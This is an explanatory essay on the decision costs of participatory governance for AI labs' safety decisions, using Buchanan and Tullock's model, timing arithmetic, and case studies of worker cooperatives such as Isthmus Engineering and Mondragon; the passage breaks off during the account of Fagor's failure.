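# Decision costs of participatory governance for AI labs and safety standards

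## What decision costs are and when delay matters

Participatory governance is any arrangement that gives people a say in the decisions of an organisation that affects them. That say can range from consultation to a binding vote, and it can belong to employees, outside groups or the general public. Worker-owned firms and elected workplace councils are long-established forms. More recently, researchers and campaigners have proposed similar arrangements for frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and for the safety standards those labs follow.

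In 2026 some of the pressure came from inside the labs. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that society may need the option to buy time. In November Axios reported that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted new training to stop altogether, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog essay from the same month, urged lab staff to organise so they could jointly question, or refuse to build, a model design that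 is harder to monitor.

This leaves open who should have a say in a lab's safety decisions and how long it takes to consult them. A company can spend half a year consulting its staff about holiday policy without harm, but a dangerous model could cause harm while a lab spends that long deciding whether to withdraw it.

### Working hours and elapsed time

Decision costs are the working hours and the elapsed time a group spends reaching a decision. Two decisions can use the same number of working hours but take very different amounts of time. Thirty people who meet once for an hour use thirty working hours and finish the same morning. Five people who meet for an hour a week over six weeks also use thirty working hours, but they finish five weeks after they began. If something dangerous is running in the meantime, it has five more weeks to do harm under the second schedule.

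The decision cost that matters most for safety is decision time, the time from when a matter is raised to when a binding decision is made on it. Much of it is spent waiting for papers, notice periods or a member who is travelling. Decision time delays any safety response, which is an action that prevents or limits harm from a system, such as halting a training run, withdrawing a model or issuing a rule.

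How much power participants have also affects how long a decision takes. The lawyer and philosopher Schwartz, in *Voice Without Say* (2013), separates "voice", the right to express a view, from "say", the power to put that view into effect. An organisation that offers only voice can close a consultation on a fixed date whether or not anyone agrees. If it gives people say, enough of them must agree before it can act, which can take much longer.

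### Why agreement gets expensive

The standard economic treatment of decision costs is Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding text of public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. They imagine a person who must choose, before any dispute arises, how many members of a group have to agree before the group acts. That person expects two kinds of cost. In the model, external costs are the harm a decision does to members whose agreement the group did not need. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting the required number to agree.

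External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises. They are highest when any single member can commit everyone. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where any resident can order street repairs and all taxpayers share the bill. A resident who orders a repair gets the whole benefit but pays only a small share of the cost, so the town repairs far too many streets. External costs reach zero only when everyone must agree, because nobody consents to a decision that will leave them worse off.

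Decision costs, by contrast, rise with the number of members who must agree, and they rise most steeply near unanimity. If 51 members out of 100 must agree and one of them makes exorbitant demands, the others can turn to someone else. If all 100 must agree, the group can't replace anyone, so every member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in groups of any size the cost of bargaining to unanimity might approach infinity, counting the bargains that never happen.

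The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. The invented figures below show these costs for a group of ten, in thousands of dollars per member.

| Members who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 6 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| 7 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | 52 | 53 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

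The group should require seven votes here. A simple majority of six does almost as well, though Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special in majority rule and thought it ideal for only a limited set of decisions. They also thought a group should use different voting rules for different kinds of decisions. They expected a rational person to insist on near-unanimity, and accept the delay, when a decision could take away people's property or rights.

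The example shows that high stakes alone do not determine whether a lab should consult more people or fewer. If a bad decision would do four times as much harm, the external costs quadruple and the cheapest rule moves up to eight votes. If instead delay is dangerous, so that decision costs double, the cheapest rule drops to five. A decision about a hazardous AI model may well have both features. With both changes, the total cost rises from 30 to 78 and the cheapest rule is seven again, though the two shifts cancel only because of the numbers used here.

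Two features of the model limit how well it applies to AI labs. First, unanimity removes external costs only for those who vote, so lab employees could unanimously approve a release that harms the public. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge the group as long as the harm to those left out exceeds the extra decision costs of including them. For a technology that could affect almost anyone, this points to an enormous electorate and very slow decisions. Second, the model assumes that people choose the rule without knowing which side of later disputes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock concede that it has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable from the start, and staff whose pay depends on releases may be one such coalition.

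Inaction can do harm too. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, points out that a group that fails to act jointly may leave an existing external cost in place. So a rule that eight of ten voters must agree is incomplete unless it says what they must agree to. Three voters can prevent a lab's training run if starting it requires eight votes, or keep it going if halting it requires eight.

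### Differing interests and pooled knowledge

A group of a hundred can sometimes reach agreement more easily than a group of six. The legal scholar Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, explains this chiefly by how far the members' interests diverge. He divides the costs of collective decisions into those of the process itself, such as informing the owners, discussing, and making and breaking coalitions, and those of the bad decisions that a flawed process produces, for instance when a well-informed faction controls the agenda. He argues that both are likely to rise as interests diverge.

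His evidence comes from the kinds of firm that exist. Farmers' marketing cooperatives usually handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risks. Employee-owned firms tend to be owned by one class of workers who do similar jobs, such as the drivers of a bus company or the senior lawyers of a law firm. Many leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, which didn't reward hard work but left little to argue about. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, had already concluded that employee ownership is relatively efficient in a broad range of circumstances, as long as the employees in control have very similar interests.

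This evidence is indirect. Hansmann infers the costs from the scarcity of firms with mixed ownership, without measuring how long decisions take, and he admits that it is unclear whether the process or the bad decisions cause most of the harm. The distinction matters here because only the process takes up available time. Schwartz disputes the broader inference that rare arrangements must be inefficient. He argues that participation is rare in ordinary firms because owners and managers choose the structure and would lose from participation even where it made the firm more productive. If he is right, the types of firms that survive are weaker evidence about decision costs than Hansmann supposes.

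Another reply accepts that deliberation has costs but holds that it also has benefits. Gerlsbeck and Herzog (2020), in *The epistemic potentials of workplace democracy*, argue that democratic bodies are good at re-examining and revising their own decisions, which helps companies in uncertain, changing conditions. Frey, Gnisa and Lopez (2026), in *Democratic Innovation in Mondragon*, contrast Hansmann's argument with the argument that collective deliberation also draws on practical knowledge a lone manager lacks. They study a group of Spanish worker cooperatives, firms that their workers own and control on the basis of one member, one vote. They describe the research on whether democracy and efficiency conflict as contradictory.

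Distinguishing differing interests from differing knowledge resolves part of the disagreement. The engineer who watches a model's logs and the researcher who tests it for dangerous abilities know different things, but they may want the same outcome. Asking both takes little effort and could prevent a serious mistake. A lab's investors and the people living with its products may want different outcomes, and more information will not necessarily make them agree. The costs Hansmann describes arise mostly in groups with differing interests, while the gains Gerlsbeck and Herzog describe are available in both kinds of group.

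But those gains take time. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes deliberation as inherently slow, because people need time to understand other views and revise their own, and rushing them prevents the changes of mind that make deliberation worthwhile. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for companies, governments, researchers and civil society to govern language models jointly, lists the mismatch between fast AI development and slow deliberation among its unsolved problems. Neither work specifies how much delay would be too much.

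### The timing condition

That depends on the available time, which runs from the first sign of a danger to the point after which no response can prevent the harm. A response succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + time to act ≤ available time.

Detection time here runs from the first sign of a problem until somebody recognises and raises it. Time to act is how long it takes to carry out the response once the decision is binding.

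Fire engineers make the same comparison when they design buildings, weighing the time people need to escape against the time before smoke and heat overcome them. Purser (2003), in *ASET And RSET*, observes that designers concentrate on how fast people move along escape routes, although the time before anyone starts moving is often longer. In computer security, human decisions and approvals also typically take up most of the time in a coordinated response to an attack, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026). The software presented in that paper analyses the evidence in less than a minute. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) also includes the delay in carrying out a fix in its model of defence. A lab that speeds up its monitoring but not its approvals may gain very little.

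In an invented case, the logs of a released model contain the first sign on day 0 that criminals are using it to break into hospital networks. After day 12 nobody can prevent the damage. Staff need three days to notice the pattern and raise it, and two days to withdraw the model and shut off access, which leaves seven days for the decision. A safety lead who decides alone in one day completes the response on day 6. An elected staff committee that takes five days completes it on day 10. If all staff debate for 14 days, they complete it on day 19, a week too late to prevent the damage, however good the debate is.

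In practice, nobody knows on day 0 that the limit is day 12. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for estimating human error, designed mainly for nuclear plants, accounts for this by treating both the time available and the time required as uncertain. It calculates the probability, P<sub>t</sub>, that time runs out. It separately estimates P<sub>c</sub>, the probability that people fail at the task itself, whether in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating between teams. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

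The formula measures the value of pooled knowledge and the cost of delay on the same scale. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the available time in the hospital case is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 30 days, and that wider deliberation makes a wrong decision less likely.

| Who decides | Response complete | Chance of a wrong decision | Chance of being late | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
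| Safety lead | Day 6 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Staff committee | Day 10 | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| All staff | Day 19 | 5% | 67% | 68% |

The lead does best, despite being the most likely to make the wrong decision. If the lab detects the problem in one day rather than three, the committee finishes on day 8, which is in time in all three cases. Its chance of failure falls to 10%, while the lead's stays at 30%. Faster detection therefore makes the committee a better choice than the lead, but the all-staff debate, which now finishes on day 17, is as likely to be late as before. A lab that wants more people involved in its safety decisions should look at its monitoring as well as its voting rules.

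Legal definitions can leave no time for deliberation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models, in most cases require companies to report an incident only after harm has occurred. If the response was meant to prevent that harm, a process that waits for the report will be too late, however fast it is.

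Some dangers move too fast for deliberation. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can finish in under five minutes, while other intrusions spread over days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that the steps can overlap, since automatic limits or precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. People can still have a say in such a system, but they must have it earlier, when the organisation chooses the limits. Buchanan and Tullock distinguished choosing rules from deciding cases under them, and expected agreement on general rules to be easier because nobody yet knows whom a rule will hurt. A lab also has time in a quiet month to argue at length about what should trigger a shutdown.

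### What happens while people talk

The cost of each day of deliberation depends on the default, which is whether the disputed activity continues or stops while the decision is pending. If it continues, the expected daily loss is the daily chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If it stops, the loss is the benefit the activity would have produced that day.

A lab might spend 14 days debating whether to withdraw a model that produces $2 million of benefit a day but could cause a $10 billion disaster (both dollar figures are invented).

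| Daily chance of disaster | 14 days with the model running | 14 days with the model switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $140 million | $28 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | $28 million | $28 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.4 million | $28 million |

With the model running, the same debate costs $1.4 million or $140 million, depending on the daily chance of disaster. The participants' time adds only $120,000, for twenty people spending three hours on each of ten working days at $200 an hour. Leaving the model on costs the same as switching it off when the daily chance of disaster is one in 5,000. The lab should switch the model off during the debate if the chance is higher and leave it on if it is lower, but that chance is often what is in dispute.

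Stopping first also changes the timing condition. In the hospital case, if staff could withdraw the model provisionally, it would be offline on day 5, and a 14-day debate could follow without missing any deadline. This works only where stopping removes the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that once effects have spread into other systems, shutting down the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place. A provisional stop for a false alarm also costs $28 million if a two-week debate follows.

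Who bears the costs affects which default a company will pick for itself. Suppose the whole $2 million a day goes to the lab, but the lab would bear only a tenth of the disaster and outsiders would bear the rest. At one chance in 1,000 a day, running the model costs the lab an expected $1 million a day, so it gains by leaving the model on. The expected cost to everyone, including the lab, is $10 million a day. The other $9 million is an external cost, which gives outsiders a reason to want a say in the default even if they take no part in the debate. Competition adds to the lab's incentive to keep the model on. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

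The default also affects how people argue, because whoever prefers it gains from every postponement. A model's supporters can call for more evidence and another meeting while it is running, and its opponents can do the same while it is off. Buchanan and Tullock's stubborn bargainer doesn't need a veto if delay already produces the outcome they want. A time limit on the debate restrains this, provided the rule also specifies what happens if the limit passes without a decision.

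Averages are a weak guide when harm is irreversible, because later gains can't make up for it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* gives three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before anyone has confirmed harm: the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both how the risk develops and the harm that results. The third condition is also a reason to involve more people, since a lab may see its model being misused but never see the victims.

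Where averages do apply, they give a rough test of whether a debate is worth holding. If the model stays on and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing the $10 billion disaster, a 14-day debate must lower the eventual chance of that disaster by at least 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the model is switched off during the debate, a reduction of 0.28 points is enough.

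## Worker cooperatives: time spent in meetings and effects on performance

Workers in a cooperative elect the board or sit on it themselves, and the firm competes with others in which a few managers make the decisions. If group decisions were ruinously slow, cooperatives should lose a lot of working time to meetings or produce less than their rivals.

### Meeting hours and waiting time

In 2021 the University of Wisconsin Center for Cooperatives surveyed cooperatives across the United States, and in 2024 it published results for 73 worker cooperatives. The median cooperative had eight members and held 11 board meetings a year. Meetings lasted two hours or less in 80% of cases. More than a third of the cooperatives said their boards spent too little time on risk management.

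The centre's next survey, reported in *2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative* (Berner and Liang, 2025), included 71 similar worker cooperatives, with a median of seven members and a maximum of 180. In 63% of them every member sat on the board, and only 28 had a chief executive. Boards of all types of cooperative, including credit unions and food shops, met an average of 12 times a year for about two hours each time.

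The surveys did not use random samples. For the second, the centre compiled its list from partner organisations' member lists and public contact details, and 12% of the organisations it approached were included in the analysis. Cooperatives whose members are tired of meetings may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. One person, usually the chief executive, answered for each organisation. About half of the respondents had also taken part in 2021, so the second survey only weakly confirms the first.

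Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of the working hours involved. A member who attends 11 two-hour meetings a year spends 22 hours in them, or 1.1% of a 2,000-hour working year. In a cooperative of eight where everyone attends, the total is 176 hours, or about a month's work for one person. An hour's reading before each meeting would raise each member's share to about 1.7%.

The wait between meetings is a larger obstacle to a fast response. Eleven evenly spaced meetings a year are 33 days apart, so a matter that arises at a random time waits an average of 16.6 days for the next one. If the board meets monthly but skips August, the average rises to nearly 18 days, because a matter is more likely to arise during a long gap than a short one. If members discuss a matter at one meeting and vote at the next, a decision takes about 50 days on average under the evenly spaced schedule, even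 if the discussion lasts only an hour.

A board can shorten the wait without spending more time in meetings, as these three schedules show.

| Schedule | Hours per member a year | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of a meeting within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 meetings of 2 hours | 22 | 17 days | 33 days | 21% |
| 22 meetings of 1 hour | 22 | 8 days | 17 days | 42% |
| 52 meetings of 25 minutes | 22 | 3.5 days | 7 days | 100% |

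In the hospital example, staff had seven days to decide whether to withdraw a model. A board that meets 11 times a year has about a one in five chance of having a meeting scheduled in that time. A group that meets weekly would have one, which is enough if the question can be settled in 25 minutes.

Boards can also call extra meetings, which would cut the wait for urgent matters to whatever notice the rules require. Eight people who work in one building could meet the same afternoon. Two emergency meetings of two hours each would bring each member's total to 26 hours a year, or 1.3% of working time. The wait of over two weeks would then apply only to matters that nobody treats as urgent, but these may include early warnings that nobody has yet recognised as important.

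An alternative is to let one person act immediately and answer to the board later. Many worker cooperatives seem poorly prepared for this. Most of those in Berner and Liang's survey had no chief executive. Of those that did, only 36% had a plan for replacing that person in an emergency, compared with 75% of all cooperatives with a chief executive.

### Isthmus Engineering

Isthmus Engineering & Manufacturing, an American company that designs and builds custom automated machinery, has a far larger board than the median cooperative. Billeaux, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found in *Worker Cooperative Case Study* that about 50 people worked there, 29 of them owners. All 29 sat on the board, which usually met every two weeks in the evening, so a matter would wait a week on average for the next meeting. If we assume each meeting took two hours, each owner would spend 52 hours a year in them,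 and all 29 together would spend about 1,500 hours, or three-quarters of a full-time job.

The board keeps its workload down by delegating. Twelve permanent committees handle matters such as finance, safety, personnel and equipment, and members receive their normal wage for committee hours. A committee typically studies a question and returns with a proposal, so 29 people don't have to work out the details together. The customer relations committee selects projects and assigns staff to them. Once a project is under way, its manager can make decisions to meet a customer's needs without anyone's approval, and shop-floor workers can make small changes without first going to the designers.

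The sales group handles ordinary proposals itself but refers a proposal to the full board if the margin is low or the customer might cause problems. Some customers also raise ethical questions. The bylaws already forbid building anything for the military, so the owners don't have to debate that again whenever a military customer calls.

The board also decides what to do when work runs short. One owner described reviewing everyone's jobs and hours and cutting some people from 40 hours a week to 30 or 25 to avoid layoffs. A manager could probably have decided more quickly whom to lay off. But the cuts applied to owners as well as employees, and a downturn in orders leaves time for that kind of discussion.

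The owners agreed quickly on one large investment. Their building had become so full that they were losing potential customers. One member said they did some research, raised the matter at board level and, after an hour's discussion, agreed to investigate a $4 million building. The firm moved to its new premises in 2004. The hour covered only the decision to investigate, and Billeaux and colleagues don't report how long the rest of the process took. Agreement was also easier because everyone could see the overcrowding and the cooperative alone took on the debt, whereas members had put up their own homes as security for an earlier building. Even so, one member nearing retirement had reservations about borrowing again when the firm was free of debt.

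Ending someone's membership was much harder. In the 1990s the board went through a long and difficult series of terminations. At the time of the study, removing a member required the votes of 90% of the board. If all 29 owners vote, 27 must agree, so any three can block the removal. This is close to the unanimity rule, under which Buchanan and Tullock expected bargaining costs to rise sharply. Delay also favours the member facing removal, who presumably keeps a vote on everything else until the board reaches 90%.

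In the 2000s the firm began to screen applicants much more carefully. Employees can apply for membership after two years, and the board considers one applicant at a time. Unless two-thirds of the members reject the application at the outset, the board interviews the applicant, who then attends its meetings during a review of up to three months. The applicant fails if more than three to five members vote no, depending on the size of the membership. The delay does little harm because the applicant already works there, while a mistaken admission could lead to another long dispute over removal.

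Some members complained that decisions took a lot of time and could be stressful, although nobody Billeaux and colleagues interviewed thought the company was badly managed. Others said that having so few managers and procedures made it quick. Both groups may be right, because project staff can act alone, while decisions that need 29 people go to the board.

Meeting hours don't include all the time members spend on decisions. Some members sounded out colleagues before raising an idea, to check that they had support or that the idea made sense. This probably made board meetings shorter, but it took up working hours outside them. Newer members were reluctant to speak in front of the whole board because they did not know the history behind its decisions. They found it easier to ask questions in committees, so the full board could miss what they knew unless a committee passed it on.

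The owners worried that growth would make these problems worse. They had kept the workforce at about 50 for 15 years, partly by choice, and some thought they might have to replace the all-owner board with an elected one if membership grew. Committees helped postpone that change, although one member recalled a fight to get them accepted.

Isthmus has lasted as a cooperative since 1982 in a volatile, high-technology business, even though its owners include engineers, machinists, electricians and assemblers. Hansmann expects worker ownership to succeed mainly where the owners do similar jobs and have similar interests. Billeaux and colleagues conclude that the case refines his claim without refuting it. The owners choose new members who are willing to help run the firm and committed to keeping it going.

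The owners also have a common financial stake. They receive their wages only if the company is profitable, and the firm distributes part of the profit by hours worked, regardless of skill. Engineers said they would probably defer to machinists and assemblers when the board considers a new workshop machine, so differences in knowledge can make a decision easier. Owners disagreed more sharply about membership and money. Some believed that each new member would increase the firm's earnings, while others expected their own share to shrink.

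Isthmus is a single successful firm, so its case can't establish how often similar firms fail. Billeaux and colleagues interviewed 25 workers who volunteered, about half the workforce, and had little access to financial documents. They warn that some interviewees had a motive to present the firm as effective. Isthmus also builds machines to order and spends nothing on speculative research, so its board rarely has to commit to a product before a customer has asked for it.

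### A cooperative and its rival

*How Power Shapes Knowledge-Intensive Work* (Young-Hyman, 2016) came closer to isolating decision costs by comparing two firms in the American automation industry, given the pseudonyms Northern Cooperative and Southern Incorporated. The firms were founded a year apart, are 100 miles apart by road, compete for clients and recruit from the same colleges. Most workers at Northern are owners and sit on the board, while four people own and control Southern. Young-Hyman worked as an intern at both firms and combined observations from that work with their administrative records.

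Young-Hyman found that project teams under shared control performed worse when their members interacted more across occupations, although management researchers often recommend such close collaboration on complex problems. One reason was that conflict is harder to resolve when power is shared than when it is concentrated. If an engineer and an assembler disagree at a firm like Southern, a superior can settle the matter, whereas colleagues of equal standing may have to argue until one gives way. Shared control also made it harder to coordinate internally the work of the sales representatives and project managers who deal with customers.

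Two firms can differ for many reasons besides ownership, so this comparison can't establish how large the effect is in general, but it suggests that a cooperative should be selective about which decisions it opens to everyone. Northern's workers specialised more than Southern's, and the owners of Isthmus leave most project decisions to the people doing the work.

### Productivity and survival

High decision costs across a whole firm should lower its productivity. Young-Hyman, Magne and Kruse (2022), in *A Real Utopia Under What Conditions?*, tested this with French data. They expected democratic firms to do best in knowledge-intensive industries, because such firms give authority to the people with relevant knowledge and encourage them to share it.

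Young-Hyman's *From Tradeoff to Advantage* describes a study that used tax records to follow about 2,500 worker cooperatives from 2005 to 2015. The researchers matched the cooperatives with conventional firms of similar age, size, industry and location. They also identified firms that became cooperatives during the period, which let them compare each firm before and after the change.

In knowledge-intensive industries such as technology, finance, professional services and healthcare, firms that converted became nearly 9% more productive on average, relative to similar firms that did not. In industries with routine tasks and easily measured output, the researchers found no significant productivity advantage. Young-Hyman's explanation is that in those industries the gains from solving problems together do not outweigh the costs of participation.

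The 9% gain already accounts for time spent in meetings, because hours in a board meeting add nothing to a firm's sales. The benefits of conversion must therefore have outweighed the lost time. Lower staff turnover may explain some of these benefits. A further analysis of more than 1.5 million employment records found that high earners in cooperatives were 25% less likely to leave than similar workers in conventional firms, even though the cooperatives paid them less. Long service might also reduce decision costs, if experienced members already know the precedents that newer owners at Isthmus did not.

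But firms do not convert to cooperatives at random. A workforce that already cooperates well may be more likely both to take over its company and to improve its performance. Matching firms by size and industry does not remove that difference, and comparing a firm with its own past removes only part of it.

Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, approaches this problem by studying Italian firms in financial trouble. In a worker buyout, employees acquire such a firm's assets and continue it as a cooperative. Benveniste compared 93 buyouts with 326 firms that restructured in the same year but stayed under conventional ownership, and matched each buyout on whether it was in manufacturing. Three years before the change, the two groups had similar wages, size and hiring rates. In some cases, workers only learned that a buyout was possible from a bankruptcy official or an outside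 accountant, which makes their choice somewhat closer to chance.

Value added per worker was 14% higher after a buyout, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Financial data covered only 34 of the buyouts and 190 of the comparison firms, and a sample that small could miss a modest gain or loss. The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. When Benveniste compared all the cooperatives in the data with conventional firms, adjusting for province, sector and year, the cooperatives appeared to be about 30% less productive. *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms in France* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2012), an earlier French study based on large representative samples, found worker-controlled firms at least as productive as conventional ones.

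The Italian cooperatives also had fewer managers. A buyout raised the probability that a firm had no managerial layer by about 15 percentage points. Five years after the buyout, the cooperatives' survival rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the comparison firms.

Survival is the result most relevant to whether cooperatives respond in time, because a firm that repeatedly reacts too late to lost customers or cash shortages is likely to close. But Benveniste offers other explanations for survival. Worker-owners have both their jobs and their savings in one firm, so they have reason to avoid risk. Their pay also adjusts to bad years, because after a buyout base wages fell by about 9% and members became eligible for a share of any profits.

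The buyouts also changed who worked at these firms. Employment fell by about a quarter in the short run, then recovered. Benveniste thinks many of those who left did so voluntarily, because joining meant investing their own money in an uncertain venture. Those who stayed had accepted that risk, and may have found it easier to agree than the original workforce would have.

### The lack of direct timings

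No study found so far, including these, measures the time from the day somebody raises a matter to the binding vote. Despite the favourable French results, Young-Hyman says in Pitt Business' *Trevor Young-Hyman, Assistant Professor of Business Administration and Sociology* that shared governance can also be "costly, slow, and ineffective". Benveniste cites one measured delay, from Uruguay, where firms that workers took over after bankruptcy stood idle for 14.2 months on average. But those takeovers often involved strikes, factory occupations and legal disputes, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly an established cooperative makes decisions.

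Productivity figures are a poor measure of decision delays, because they can hide a rare but serious one. Suppose a cooperative produces 9% more than its rival in ordinary years, but once a decade its board responds too late to an emergency and the firm loses half a year's output. Over the ten years it still produces about 3.5% more than the rival. If the harm from the late response falls on outsiders, it may not show up in the firm's output at all.

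Dated board minutes could provide better evidence. A researcher could record when a matter first came up, when the members voted and when the firm carried out the decision, and compare cooperatives with conventional competitors, as Young-Hyman did with Northern and Southern. The average time would not be enough, since a firm that usually decides within a week may still take months over a dispute like the membership terminations at Isthmus.

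## Mondragon: votes on strategy, managers for daily decisions

The Mondragon Corporation, based in Spain's Basque Country, is a federation of 83 self-managed cooperatives that employs around 70,000 people. Some of the cooperatives have thousands of members. Members vote on strategy about once a year and elect a council to supervise management, rather than all sitting on the board as the owners of Isthmus do. Managers and engineers make the daily decisions.

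### The assembly, the councils and management

Frey and colleagues reconstructed this system from eight interviews, four of them at two cooperatives. One makes car parts and employs about 4,000 people worldwide, and the other develops industrial software and employs about 80. They chose this pair because Hansmann argues that democracy is harder when owners have differing interests. That should make it harder in the larger firm, where engineers, supervisors and machine operators are all owners.

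The general assembly of all members is the highest body. It meets every year and decides on large investments and new lines of business. At the car-parts maker, members voted to move into components for electric vehicles and to build a new factory. At the software firm, they voted to open an overseas branch and to switch to open-source development.

The assembly elects a governing council, whose members normally serve up to four years. Elections are staggered so that some experienced members always remain. The council appoints the top managers, and below them the firm works much like a conventional company. When the car-parts maker needed new melting technology for aluminium components, senior engineers chose it without discussing it with shop-floor workers. The firm also uses time studies to set the pace of work at new machines.

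A separate social council, elected by the whole workforce, carries information between the shop floor and management. It collects workers' concerns at monthly meetings and can require the engineer or supervisor responsible for a problem to work on a solution, but it can't dictate the solution. The car-parts maker also holds weekly "quality circles", where workers, supervisors and engineers discuss everyday problems. The table shows how long a new matter would wait for each body's next scheduled meeting, if meetings are evenly spaced.

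| Body at the car-parts maker | Meets | Average wait | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality circle | Weekly | 3.5 days | Discusses and advises |
| Social council | Monthly | 15 days | Assigns problems to responsible staff |
| Governing council | Monthly | 15 days | Appoints managers and returns plans for revision |
| General assembly | Yearly | 6 months | Takes binding votes on strategy |

An assembly can meet sooner in an emergency. The current Basque cooperative law, published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2020), lets the governing council call an extraordinary assembly at any time, with 10 to 60 days' notice. Members who hold 20% of the votes can also demand one, but the council has 30 days to call it before they can go to court. The council can therefore bring a matter to a vote in as little as 10 days, but it can also lawfully delay a vote that members demand for up to 90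 days.

Even with the shortest notice, the assembly would meet three days too late for the seven-day decision in the hospital example. The law waives the notice if every member is present or represented and all agree to hold the meeting. Eight people could meet those conditions, but 3,000 almost certainly could not. The law sets no minimum notice for the governing council.

### A four-year plan from draft to vote

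Every four years the assembly votes on an innovation plan, which sets the firm's long-term technological direction. Management and the research department write the draft and consult the social council early on about what employees need. The draft then goes to the governing council, which considers whether it serves all the members and can send it back if a majority seems unlikely to support it. If the governing council is satisfied, it puts the plan to the assembly. If the assembly approves the plan, the governing council passes it to management, and engineers turn it into specific projects without asking the members again.

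The head of research at the car-parts maker said disagreement at the final assembly is very unlikely, because managers hear objections from both councils every month. Most of the time and effort spent agreeing on a plan therefore comes before the assembly meets.

The governing council is also supposed to protect members from overly favourable presentations. When the software firm's general manager proposed an office in Latin America, the council president's job was to make sure members understood the risks. Members asked how they would know whether a distant manager's profit reports were true. One recommendation was to hire outside accountants to check the books every three months.

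Frey and colleagues argue that this system reduces the time and conflict involved in deliberation. Members leave technical details to engineers and vote as owners, who all gain when the firm is competitive. They could be much more sharply divided over the design of a particular machine, because some would have to work faster or could no longer use their skills. The drawback is that the assembly makes little use of the varied practical knowledge that Gerlsbeck and Herzog consider the main strength of workplace democracy. Quality circles and project teams gather some of that knowledge, but managers decide what to do with it.

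The study did not measure decision times or working hours. It infers that the costs are manageable from how the system works and from Mondragon's long commercial success, which could have other causes. Only one of the eight interviewees had a shop-floor background, and most of the others held management or innovation posts. One author works at Mondragon University, which belongs to the group, although the paper states that the university had no influence on the research.

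A clear vote also does not guarantee quick action. After the software firm's assembly approved the switch to open-source development, the change was slow because some long-serving developers did not want to learn the new methods. Management could not threaten to dismiss them, so it started with volunteers and gave the others projects that suited their existing skills.

### The aluminium vapours

The car-parts maker introduced new technology for recycling aluminium, to save money and reduce its environmental impact. The process gave off vapours that made working nearby very uncomfortable. Workers raised the problem at meetings of the social council, which called for the project to stop. In response, engineers developed a way of cleaning the recycled aluminium before melting it.

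The social council had no formal power to stop anything. According to Frey and colleagues, managers take its requests seriously because they are appointed by a governing council that the workers elect, and because they will need the assembly's votes for their next plan. Interviewees thought the council had enough moral authority without formal rights. It could also reach the right people directly, since one of its members attends the engineers' monthly meeting. A staff committee in a conventional company could make the same request, but staff there could not vote out the people who appoint the managers.

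The episode is weaker evidence about speed, because the study gives no dates. If the complaint waited for a scheduled meeting, the average wait for a hearing would have been about two weeks. Frey and colleagues also don't say whether the firm suspended the process while the engineers looked for a remedy. Without a veto, work continues by default until management decides otherwise, whereas a legal right to stop dangerous work would let a worker step away at once.

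Success was also more likely in this case because the people exposed to the vapours could notice them without special monitoring, and because the engineers found a solution that let the firm keep recycling. The researchers found no other clear case of discontent, so this one can't show how often managers ignore such requests.

### The failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos

Mondragon's first cooperative, founded in 1956, was also the first to have a social council. It became Fagor Electrodomésticos, a maker of refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances. *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives* (Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2020) describes how Fagor grew into a multinational with 18 plants in six countries and 10,543 employees at its peak in 2006. Only about 3,000 were members, most of them in the Basque factories. Employees of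 the foreign companies Fagor bought could not join.

In 2005 Fagor bought the French manufacturer Brandt, largely with borrowed money. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa (2018), in *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon*, put the price at €162 million and report that Fagor's debts equaled 81% of its assets when the financial crisis began. Then the Spanish housing market collapsed. Builders stopped fitting out new kitchens, and households put off replacing old appliances. Between 2008 and 2012 the number of units Fagor sold in Spain fell by 41.8% and prices fell by 5.3%, which together imply a drop of about 45% in Spanish revenue. Fagor's sales across all markets fell by a third between 2007 and 2012, and by 2012 its debts had reached 97% of its assets.

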